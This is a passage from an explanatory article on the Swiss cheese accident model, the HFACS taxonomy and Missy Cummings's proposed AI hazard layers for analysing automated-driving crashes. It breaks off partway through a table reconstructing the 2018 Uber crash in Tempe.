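# The Swiss cheese accident model in AI hazard analysis and the classification of automated-driving hazards

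## The Swiss cheese model and the basics of automated driving

The Swiss cheese model explains accidents in systems that have several safeguards, such as airliners, hospitals and nuclear power plants. Each safeguard is represented by a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm follows only when the holes in successive slices line up and let a hazard through. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model in the late 1980s and the 1990s to account for the human and organisational errors behind large disasters. Safety researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, including the software that drives cars, but they disagree about how well it fits. Investigators who use the model sort causes into categories drawn from the study of pilots and other human operators, but a trained AI model can fail in ways that those people do not.

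### Hazards, accidents and incidents

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, whether or not harm has yet occurred. Bald tyres on a car are a hazard, even if the car runs for months in dry weather without trouble. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, such as the car sliding into a cyclist when the driver brakes for a red light on a wet road. The term "incident" covers accidents as well as events that nearly became accidents or broke a safety rule. If the car slid over the stop line but stopped a metre from the cyclist, that would be an incident but not an accident.

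Several defences stood between the tyres and the cyclist. The car had a yearly inspection, the driver could have looked at the tread, and the anti-lock brakes kept the wheels turning. Each of these successive defences between a hazard and harm is a layer, and each layer has gaps. For example, an inspection in March does not protect against tyres that wear out in October.

A hazard taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for sorting hazards or their causes. A firm with a fleet of vans might use "worn parts", "weather" and "driver inattention", and would put the slide at the red light under the first two. With a thousand such records, the firm can see whether to spend its money on tyres or on training. But it can't separately count a cause that has no category, because the clerk will put it under "other" or under a heading that misdescribes it.

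### Reason's model

In an older model, safety specialists pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, describe the version that Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, developed from work begun in the 1930s. The five dominoes are a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault such as a violent temper, an unsafe act, the accident, and the injury. Each knocks over the next, so removing any one prevents the injury. Heinrich focused mostly on the unsafe act.

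Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, looked at five disasters of the 1980s: the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, the fire at King's Cross station in London and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. A single sequence of causes explains these disasters poorly, because each required several separate chains of events to meet. Every chain was necessary, but none was enough alone. Many of the root causes had been present long before anyone on the spot could have recognised an emergency.

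Reason therefore separated two kinds of human contribution to accidents. An active failure is an error or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the hazard, and its effect is immediate. A latent condition is a weakness that comes from earlier design, management or maintenance and stays hidden until other events expose it. Both were present in the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry accident at Zeebrugge. The active failure was leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The latent conditions were that the crew was overworked and understaffed, and that managers were pressing it to keep a tight schedule for docking at Dover. Such conditions can persist through many safe crossings. On the day, an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities had also left the ship trimmed nose-down. Reason calls such circumstances local triggers, which nobody can fully foresee.

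The numbers in the 1990 paper come from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%, so people had produced at least 92% of them. Yet Reason put the share that operators had initiated at only about 8% of the total. That figure may come from failures to follow procedures, which were 16% of the human performance problems and therefore a little over 8% of all causes. If so, it depends on how the causes are sorted. Lack of knowledge or training made up another 18% of the human performance problems and miscommunication 6%, and an analyst who attributed some of those to operators would get a larger number.

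Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens that live in a body and cause disease only in combination with something else, such as stress or a toxin. Somebody with enough access and knowledge can look for latent conditions before an accident happens, so safety staff should gain more from looking for them than from trying to prevent each particular slip. Reason called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and warned that it would fail if investigators could find latent conditions only in hindsight, after a specific accident in a specific system.

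A drawing in the 1990 paper shows five planes, one behind another, rather than slices of cheese. The planes represent the parts of any organisation that produces something: decision makers, line management, preconditions (reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce), productive activities, and defences. Only the last plane consists of safeguards. For example, a poor decision at the top can lead to weak training in one department, so that workers do not recognise a danger and commit an unsafe act.

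Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, use publications and interviews to reconstruct how the Swiss cheese model got its familiar image. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub one evening in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Wreathall brought the idea of "defence in depth" from the nuclear industry, where designers put several barriers in the way of a catastrophe. Reason later changed "latent failures" to "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, came up with the cheese comparison in the early 1990s.

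Reason kept redrawing the model in the meantime. A 1993 version has an extra arrow from management decisions straight to the defences. By then he had read many accident reports, including the Challenger report, in which the defences failed without any active error at the sharp end. A 1995 version reads from top to bottom and has separate paths for human errors and failing barriers. The 1997 version reduces the organisation to its defences, which stand between hazards and losses. Larouzee and Le Coze list five versions up to 2000 and prefer to speak of Reason's models rather than "the Reason model".

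The last version is the simplest and the most famous. Reason (2000) presented it in *Human error*, a medical journal article for readers less familiar with human-factors research than people in aviation or nuclear power. Each slice is a defence. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people, such as surgeons and pilots, or on procedures. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, shutting and moving. A driver who glances at a phone opens a hole for two seconds, while a garage that rushes its inspections leaves one open for years. Harm normally occurs only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

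In this version, active failures usually weaken the defences only briefly. Latent conditions can provoke errors in the workplace, for instance through understaffing or fatigue, and can also leave lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason added that the decisions behind latent conditions were not necessarily mistaken.

In 1990, a slice represented a part of the organisation, but by 2000 it represented a safeguard. Even readers who know the drawing well have trouble with it. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed it, without accompanying text, to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. The professionals correctly identified a slice as a barrier and a hole as a failure, but only half recognised the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

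### HFACS

To apply the Swiss cheese model to a real crash, an investigator has to know what counts as a hole. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) objected that Reason's theory never defined the holes in terms of everyday operations, and set out to define them. They started with more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined their categories with data from the army, the air force and civilian agencies. By 2000, the resulting system, HFACS, had been used to analyze about 1,000 military aviation accidents.

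HFACS has four levels. The analyst starts with the acts closest to the accident and works backwards through the preconditions that shaped them, the supervisors and finally the organisation. The 2000 report has 17 categories. Later versions have 19 because they add the physical and technological environments to the preconditions. *Cause-Effect in Accident Investigation Using HFACS-DEMATEL* also lists both as preconditions.

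| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource mismanagement; personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
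| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

Most of the distinctions among unsafe acts concern the person's mental processes. Skill-based errors happen in actions so familiar that they need little conscious thought, and they are typically failures of attention or memory. Larouzee and Le Coze recount one that Reason made at home, when he put a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot while the kettle was on and a cat was howling for its dinner. In a decision error, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation, as when a pilot chooses to fly through a line of thunderstorms instead of going round it. A perceptual error can occur when a pilot approaches a runway at night over dark, featureless ground, which makes the aircraft seem higher than it is. Shappell and Wiegmann count only the pilot's mistaken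 response to the illusion as an error.

Violations are wilful. A driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone commits a routine violation. Such habits persist only where the authorities tolerate them, so the analyst has to look next at whoever is failing to enforce the rule. Driving at 105 mph once is an exceptional violation, which is out of character for the driver and much harder to predict.

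One example is the crash of an Air Florida Boeing 737 into the Potomac River in Washington on 13 January 1982. The first officer indicated that the engine instruments did not look normal. The captain repeatedly dismissed this and continued the take-off in icing conditions with too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled.

- **Unsafe acts:** continuing the take-off was a decision error.
- **Preconditions:** the two pilots did not work together on the warning, which is crew resource mismanagement. In the 19-category version the ice also counts, as physical environment.
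- **Unsafe supervision:** if the airline had paired a domineering captain with a much weaker colleague, that was a planned inappropriate operation.
- **Organisational influences:** investigators also found problems with training and manning, which fit under resource management.

Shappell and Wiegmann discuss the crash only under the third of these headings, as a case of crew pairing. The other codes follow from their definitions. They acknowledge that the official report did not specifically address the pairing. The captain's conduct is on record, but the supervisors' part in it is a reasonable conjecture.

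HFACS keeps rough equivalents of four of Reason's five planes from 1990, but none of its 19 categories covers the fifth, the defences. Readers who think of the slices as safeguards will notice this gap in the table. "Failed or absent defenses" does appear as a label in the 2000 drawing and again in Shappell's 2005 slides, *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

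SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, based on how driving is divided between people and software. These levels are unrelated to the four levels of HFACS. At level 0 the human does all the driving, possibly with warnings or emergency braking in the background. Features at levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A level 1 feature either steers or controls the speed, and a level 2 feature does both, but a human must supervise the whole time and correct it when necessary.

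From level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set limits, without a human driver watching. A level 3 system can still prompt the person in the driving seat to take over. A level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody takes over, which allows a taxi to run with no one at the wheel. A level 5 system would work wherever and whenever a human could drive.

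The software repeats four steps many times a second. Perception combines readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to establish which objects are around the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. Prediction estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds, commonly as several possible paths, each with a probability. Planning selects a path and speed that keep the car clear of other road users and within the traffic rules. Control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

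Suppose a woman steps out from between two parked vans onto a wet road. Perception has to detect a person from a partial outline, and prediction has to give enough weight to the possibility that she will cross the road. Planning must then choose to brake, and control must brake as hard as the wet asphalt allows. Delays early in this cycle increase the stopping distance. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if the software takes an extra half-second to classify the shape as a person, the car travels 7 metres further before it starts to slow.

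Engineers handle most perception by training a neural network rather than writing rules by hand. The network is a large mathematical function with parameters that training adjusts, using many labelled examples, until the outputs match the labels well enough. Developers also use trained networks for prediction and increasingly for planning. Some train a single network to turn sensor data into a driving path, replacing the separate software for each step. A trained network's errors seldom come from a faulty line of code. The network may misclassify an object because its training examples included nothing similar, and the engineers may discover the weakness only when a vehicle encounters such an object on the road.

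The set limits in the definition above are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer has designed the system. A robotaxi company might choose the streets of one mapped city, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. If snow begins to fall, the system should detect that it is leaving its domain and stop somewhere safe. This defence works only if the detection is reliable and the developer has set the limits correctly. A domain that is too broad is a latent condition in Reason's sense, which the developer may have created long before it contributes to an accident.

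Many driverless services also have remote assistants, staff outside the vehicle who advise the automated driving system when it requests help. For example, a robotaxi that has stopped at roadworks might send camera images to an operations centre, where an assistant confirms that the vehicle may use the oncoming lane to get past. The onboard software still does the driving; a person who steers and brakes from a distance is called a remote driver. Assistants mostly respond to requests, and they rely on camera images that arrive over a mobile connection with some delay, so they can do little about a danger that develops within a second or two.

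### An error that HFACS cannot place

If the car in the case of the two vans is a level 4 taxi, its perception network might treat the woman as part of a van until it is too late, and the car would hit her. An investigator using HFACS would find nobody in the car whose act could be classified at the level closest to the accident. Skill-based errors are lapses of human attention, memory or technique, and violations require an intent to break the rule. Shappell and Wiegmann reserve perceptual error, the category that sounds closest, for a pilot's response to a false impression. In the taxi, the false impression is the failure itself, and planning and control may have worked perfectly on the wrong information.

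HFACS does include technology, but only as a precondition of somebody's unsafe act. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy*, which uses the scheme in hospitals, puts problems with equipment, networking, the human-computer interface and automation under the technical environment. This suits a level 2 car well enough. If the lane-keeping feature lets the car drift while the driver is looking at a phone, the driver's inattention is the unsafe act and the faulty feature is part of the driver's environment. The taxi has no driver, so a fault in its technology can't be a precondition of a driver's unsafe act.

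The investigator can still look for human error elsewhere. People chose the training data, approved the operational design domain and set the testing budget, and the upper levels of HFACS have categories for bad decisions of that kind. Wrong advice from a remote assistant is an ordinary decision error. These codes may all be correct, and a database of them could show how often companies skimp on testing, but it would not show how often networks fail to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian.

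Reason's own framework is slightly broader. In his 1990 paper, "productive activities" include the performance of machines as well as people, and technical faults are among the local events that can expose a latent weakness. However, the paper's diagram shows only the human contributions, and the classification tool based on the framework is even narrower. SKYbrary's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024), an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, defines HFACS as "a broad human error framework".

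Researchers have proposed four ways of dealing with the gap. The first is to add layers for AI to the Swiss cheese model. The second is to keep the human layers as they are and combine them with other methods from human-factors research. The third is to drop the layers and examine how each action that controls the vehicle could become unsafe. The fourth is to derive categories from the records of many incidents.

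## The case for adding AI layers to the model

*A Taxonomy for AI Hazard Analysis* (TAIHA), Missy Cummings's 2024 proposal, keeps the Swiss cheese model and adds layers for the oversight, design, maintenance and testing of AI. These layers would let investigators record failures that HFACS cannot classify. Cummings is an engineering professor at George Mason University who agreed in late 2021 to become senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety.

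### Moving the error from the driver to the developer

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings concludes that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events behind a crash to the beginning, where people write the code. Software also contains errors, and more of them as it grows more complex. Supporters of automated driving often cite an NHTSA figure that drivers cause 94% of crashes, and infer that cars without drivers would avoid most of them. Cummings rejects this inference because the driver's error was only the last event in those crashes, and NHTSA had warned readers not to take it for the cause. Bad lighting or a badly designed road could have come earlier.

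When a neural network replaces a human driver, a latent condition can replace what Reason calls an active failure. If a driver misjudges a gap in traffic and crashes, the crash follows the error within a second or two. An engineer might train a network on too few pictures of cyclists at dusk two years before the car hits a cyclist, and the car could drive thousands of miles without incident in the meantime.

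Cummings blames faulty software for four crashes. A driverless Pony.ai car hit a sign in October 2021, and a TuSimple tractor-trailer hit a concrete barrier in April 2022. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped suddenly while turning left, and in March 2023 another ran into the back of a bus. She explains what went wrong only in the two Cruise crashes. "Faulty software" could mean a gap in design, testing or maintenance, so the Pony.ai and TuSimple crashes support her general claim but don't illustrate any particular layer.

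Cummings adds that these errors are "far harder to mitigate" because they are latent. Reason, by contrast, thought latent conditions were a better target than slips, but he meant conditions such as understaffing, which an experienced inspector can recognise. An engineer usually cannot spot an error in a trained network by reading through its millions of parameters.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, mentions that Waymo, the other main robotaxi company, had to recall its whole fleet because the cars kept driving round stopped school buses. Because the cars run the same software, such a fault endangers children everywhere the fleet operates, rather than on one driver's route, until the company changes the software. Once engineers have found the fault, they may be able to correct it more easily than an instructor could correct a driver's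 habit, because one update can reach every car.

"Human errors in coding" is also too narrow a description of what goes wrong. In phantom braking, a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Cummings reports some evidence that shadows trigger it and suggests that a low sun may blind the sensors, but nobody knows the cause, so nobody can be sure that an engineer made an error, or identify which one. Her argument can still hold if "error" is replaced with "condition", a change that Reason made to his own terms. A company that releases a car prone to phantom braking has created a latent condition, even if its engineers followed the best practice of the day.

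### Design

Design covers developers' choices about how the system detects objects, predicts their movement and responds when it is unsure. The Cruise crash of June 2022 falls into this category. According to a report by car safety expert Michael Woon, described in IEEE Spectrum, the robotaxi began an aggressive but feasible left turn between two other cars, then braked hard halfway through and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The software had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius in the right-hand lane was about to turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars.

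Perception had therefore worked, since the software detected the Prius. Prediction produced an impossible path, and planning acted on it. Developers could have caught the error with a check that rejects any predicted turn too sharp for the other car's speed. Stopping also made matters worse. Cummings writes elsewhere that developers design these cars to stop when they cannot resolve uncertainty, which she calls an important safety feature. Stopping is a sensible defence on an empty side street but can cause a collision when the car is in the path of oncoming traffic.

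In the lecture slides *Deploying AI*, Cummings quotes a defence of the robotaxi, which is that it faced two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. That may be a fair account of the planning step, but one of the two risks existed only because of the false prediction, so the defence does not resolve the design gap.

### Testing

A gap in testing is a failure that the developer could have found before release but did not. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) warns against accepting demonstrations that make a system look almost ready for service as a substitute for tests. She wants companies and regulators to agree on criteria and certification procedures before the public can use such technology. She also argues that simulation is not enough. Engineers can simulate only the conditions they have thought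 of or recorded, but real streets also contain others.

Cummings's main example is phantom braking. IEEE Spectrum reported that in May 2022 NHTSA told Tesla it had received 758 complaints about it in Model 3 and Model Y cars. These cars have driver assistance, but Cummings reports the same behaviour in automated driving systems from many manufacturers. The complaints are only drivers' accounts, and many may describe a fright rather than a crash. Even so, their number suggests that ordinary driving exposed a problem that Tesla's tests had missed or that Tesla had not considered serious enough to delay release.

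The testing layer is easy to overuse because every fault that causes a crash on a public road has, by definition, got past the tests. An analyst could therefore record a testing gap in every case. Recording a gap gives the company useful information only if the analyst can name a test that a careful developer would have run at the time. For the left-turn crash, that might be a set of turns across fast oncoming traffic, but there may be no such test for an object that no engineer had seen before.

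### Maintenance

A network that worked well at release can become less accurate as the world changes. Cities buy new kinds of bus, companies bring out new scooters, and roadworks alter the streets. Engineers call this loss of accuracy model drift. It happens because the relationship between inputs and correct outputs no longer matches the one in the training data. The remedy is to keep collecting data and retraining the network for as long as the cars are in service.

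Cummings illustrates this with the bus crash of March 2023. The crash surprised experts, many of whom had thought such a collision nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and lidar. The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint in the middle. Cruise explained that its model had estimated the position of the rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected the lidar data.

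It is less clear that this was a failure of maintenance. Cummings illustrates drift with a hypothetical fleet that moves to a city with different buses, but she does not show that the buses around the Cruise car had changed since the company trained its model. If articulated buses were already running on those streets, the model was wrong from the start, which is a design gap. If Cruise had never tried the car behind one, there was also a testing gap. Either way, the rule that let an estimate overrule a correct lidar reading looks like a design fault. An investigator needs the training records and test logs as well as the crash data to choose among these codes.

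### Oversight

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings argues that companies should not police themselves. She says regulators should set reasonable operating boundaries for systems that use AI and issue permits accordingly, and that they need to hire people who understand the technology to do so. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she recommends that companies appoint a chief officer for AI risk or safety.

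As she describes them, none of the four crashes shows an oversight gap. A better example is the traffic jam that formed when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and stopped together, trapping another driver among them. Each car may have stopped as its designers intended. The hazard came from the number of cars that depended on one connection, which an engineer working on a single vehicle could easily overlook. A regulator could have required the company to show what the fleet would do in an outage before allowing so many cars on the streets.

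Oversight also affects how quickly companies learn. Cummings credits shared accident reports with solving problems that came with automation in commercial aviation in the 1990s. She says self-driving companies improve their own cars after each crash but do not share best practice, so one company may repeat a crash that another already understands.

### What crashed cars in California have in common

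Cummings chose the four crashes as examples, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. For that, she uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies with automated vehicles on public roads. Cummings and Bauchwitz sorted such crashes into four categories in *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*. Cummings's 2026 paper gives each category's share for California in 2023.

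| Category | Share of crashes | Grouped under | Typical event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | Perception | The car brakes for an obstacle that is not there and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Planning | Another road user does something that the software did not predict |
| Missed detections | 10% | Perception | The car runs into a pole or a gate, or drives into floodwater |
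| Planning mistakes | 7% | Planning | The software detects a cyclist correctly but chooses an unsafe path around the bicycle |

By these figures, perception accounts for 60% of crashes and planning for 40%. The paper does not state the total number of crashes. This matters most for the small categories, because 7% could mean two crashes out of 30 or 21 out of 300.

The largest category depends on an inference. A crash report can establish that another vehicle hit the car from behind after it braked hard, but it seldom shows that the car braked for nothing, so the category is labelled "possible". Cummings suspects needless braking because rear-end strikes make up only about 30% of crashes among human drivers. Some of the rear-end strikes would still have happened anyway. If 50 of 100 crashes were rear-end strikes, the human proportions would account for about 21 of them alongside the 50 other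 crashes, because 21 is 30% of 71. That would leave about 29 to explain. In IEEE Spectrum, she estimates that automated cars suffer rear-end collisions at roughly twice the human rate, which would make about 25 of the 50 surplus.

If false detections caused only the surplus, perception would account for 35% to 39% of all crashes, slightly less than the 40% for planning. Even that may be too high, since a car can also surprise the driver behind by braking abruptly for something real. The 30% baseline is also uncertain. A car that rarely ran into anything would show a high share of rear-end strikes because it had few crashes of other kinds. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found a share of 73% in earlier Californian records of cars in autonomous mode. The fall from 73% to 50% doesn't by itself mean that phantom braking became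 rarer, because the mix of companies, streets and other crashes may also have changed.

Missed detections and planning mistakes can be hard to tell apart from outside the car. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the architecture of autonomous vehicles, lists two possible causes for a 2018 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, hit a stopped fire engine. The cruise control either failed to detect the fire engine in time or detected it and ignored it. The wreckage would look the same in both cases, so only the car's internal data can show which happened, and the manufacturer usually holds that data.

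The four categories also have no separate place for prediction. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) sorts Californian reports of disengagements, in which the automated driving system hands over control or a test driver takes it, into localisation (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning, control and system faults. The left-turn crash would be a prediction fault in that scheme. Under Cummings and Bauchwitz's headings, it would probably count as an unexpected action by another driver, although the Prius driver only carried on straight ahead.

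Cummings also concludes from the Californian data that designers had anticipated missed detections and poor plans, which together caused 17% of the crashes. The kinds of crash that made up the other 83% emerged only after the cars were on real streets. This is her best evidence for testing outside simulation, but the same paper says researchers have long known that sensors and software can detect obstacles that do not exist. Designers were more likely surprised by how often these false detections led to collisions. A list of hazards drawn up beforehand could have included false detections and still ranked them far too low.

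### When a human is supervising

Cummings wants TAIHA to supplement the original Swiss cheese model, not replace it. When a person and an AI drive jointly, as they do with driver assistance, either may have contributed to a crash, so she wants investigators to use both models. A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows how badly an investigation could go wrong if it used only one.

A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Three days later, Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the driver had told the sheriff's office he was using the car's automated feature, and that the feature's role was unclear. An analyst with only the AI layers would have looked first for the fault in Tesla's software.

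The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its first findings on 15 July. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a level 2 feature despite its name. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%, according to data recovered from the car. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where all traffic must turn right. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The local news site Covering Katy points out that Tesla had given a similar account four days after the crash.

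Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) takes these findings as a sign that the software was not at fault, but the NTSB's preliminary report leaves the probable cause open. It does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal or describe what the feature was doing just before he did. The driver's arrest does not settle the cause either. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by the middle of that month, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

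The possible explanations lead to different codes in HFACS. If the driver meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal, he made a skill-based error. If he wanted the speed, he committed a violation, and if he had lost consciousness, the investigator would record an adverse physiological state as a precondition. With the AI layers, investigators could also ask whether Tesla should have designed the car to accept full acceleration towards the end of a 30 mph street while the feature was on, and whether anyone had tested how drivers behave when they override it. They could also examine the name "Full Self-Driving", to which Tesla added "(Supervised)" after experts and regulators complained that it was misleading. There is no evidence yet that the design, testing or name contributed to the crash, but an investigator who used HFACS alone could record them only as part of the driver's technological environment.

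A separate NHTSA investigation focuses more on the software. Since October 2024, the agency has been examining how Full Self-Driving performs in reduced visibility, and it has moved the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Its summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Associated Press reports that the feature had failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and similar conditions. Drivers still had a duty to watch the road, so a complete analysis would have to cover both the missing alerts and the drivers' attention.

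The joint case may be more common than the division between driver assistance and automated driving suggests. Cummings argues that no company operates a true self-driving car, because all of them depend on remote staff who interpret scenes for the car or take control of it. This is an overstatement for systems in which the onboard software keeps driving and remote staff only advise it. But if remote staff can affect what the car does, investigators need categories for their errors too, so the original model should stay in use even when nobody is in the driver's seat.

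### Are these layers barriers?

Oversight and testing fit Reason's later picture of slices as safeguards fairly well, since a regulator can refuse a permit and a test can keep a faulty network off the road. Design and maintenance are harder to fit because they produce the car and keep it running, and design can't be the safeguard against flaws that it introduces.

The layers also differ in when they act. When a pedestrian steps out from between two vans, the defences that matter in the next second are the sensors, the braking software and the brakes, whereas the test programme ended months earlier. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Safety Failures in Autonomous Driving*, by Rahardjo, Winnyarto and colleagues, uses layers that act in the moment, such as perception, planning and control. Cummings's layers are closer to stages in a product's life.

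Her best reply is that if slices have to be barriers, Reason's 1990 drawing and HFACS fail the requirement too. Most of the planes in the drawing were not defences, and HFACS leaves defences out altogether. Each stage also gives somebody a chance to remove a flaw from an earlier one. Testers can find what the designers missed, and a maintenance team can retrain a network after a near miss, before anyone is hurt.

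This reply justifies using the layers as a list of places to look, but not as a measure of protection. In the bus crash, the car had three kinds of sensor and its lidar detected the bus, so a barrier was in place and working until the car's model rejected the result. TAIHA puts all of this in the design layer. A company could have all four layers, with a strict regulator, a careful design process, a long test programme and a well-staffed maintenance team, and still sell a car whose only barrier on the road is a single camera to detect pedestrians.

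The stages also leave part of the original problem unsolved. Neither HFACS nor a bare entry under "design" would show how often networks fail to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. The Californian categories count missed detections but do not record whether poor training data or a skipped test caused them. An investigator could use both the stages and the categories, and enter the bus crash as a perception failure that began in design. With enough such entries, a company could see which stage of its work produces which failures on the road.

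### From cars to other AI

Cummings's slides in *Deploying AI* apply the lessons from cars to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". In IEEE Spectrum she argues that the AI in vehicles rests on the same principles as large language models such as ChatGPT. Both make statistical estimates from training data, of the next word or the next steering input, and do badly when the situation differs from that data. Both also need maintenance, since a language model cannot take account of a new development until its training data include it.

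Her 2026 paper extends the argument to weapons. Car companies have to report crashes, but armed forces do not publish the failures of their AI, so crashes involving self-driving cars are the best public evidence. The paper charts applications of AI on two axes, safety-criticality and non-determinism. A robot vacuum cleaner does little harm however unpredictably it moves, while self-driving cars rank high on both axes and weapons that use generative AI rank highest. If risk depends on these two properties rather than on the industry, experience with cars should help with other applications that rank high on both.

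The second axis combines two sources of unpredictability, variation in the input and randomness in the model's output. Cummings defines a fully deterministic system as one that always gives the same output for the same input. By that definition, many vision networks are deterministic once trained, but they are still unpredictable because their input is never quite the same twice. Her example is a car that behaves differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. Language models usually add randomness by sampling each word from a range of candidates. A tester can deal with this randomness by repeating the same prompt many times, but repeating the same image doesn't show how a vision network will respond when the sun is lower.

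Some of the 2026 paper's evidence about generative AI is also old. Cummings cites tests of GPT-4 and similar models, including a 53% score on spatial tasks from a 2023 study, to show that generative AI cannot reason reliably about space or mathematics. Later models are far stronger, especially in mathematics. This does not affect her broader point that a developer should measure a system's reliability in the conditions of use before trusting it with lives.

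Investigators also learn little about deliberate harm from studying cars. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses records from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from the way an organisation integrates AI into its work. The other three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The crashes that Cummings analyses are all unintentional. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, the software may be working as its developers intended, and the categories from California don't cover such a case.

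A crash is also unusually easy to notice. It has a time and a place, it leaves damage, and the company has to report it. If a chatbot gives a patient bad advice about a medicine, the harm may appear weeks later at home, and the patient and the developer may never connect it to the advice. An analyst of such harms would have far fewer cases to classify than Cummings and Bauchwitz had.

The four layers apply to other AI products more easily than the crash categories do. Any AI product has developers who design and test it, and it needs maintenance and oversight once people use it. If a hospital's diagnostic model becomes less accurate after the hospital buys a new scanner, the hospital has a maintenance problem much like that of a robotaxi company whose city buys new buses. But "struck from behind" has no counterpart in the hospital, so investigators there would have to work out categories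 of failure from the hospital's own records.

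## The case for combining the layered model with other human-factors methods

Cummings's TAIHA adds AI layers to the Swiss cheese model. Other researchers think the model mainly lacks an account of how people deal with machines, with each other and with the road, and they borrow that account from a second method. Three such combinations concern automated vehicles, and each uses a different method: the Haddon matrix, a grid of who can prevent or limit an injury and when; the SHELL model, which examines the points where a person meets the rest of a system; and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a long chart of questions about management. These combinations differ from TAIHA partly in emphasis, since two of them also give software its own layers.

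All three rest on qualitative readings of published material. None tested whether a combination predicts crashes or finds causes that the Swiss cheese model alone would miss. A well-documented crash can at least show what each added method contributes. One suitable example is the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, from which the safety researcher Carl Macrae has also derived categories of failure.

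### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Uber had fitted the car with an automated driving system it was still developing. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

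| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
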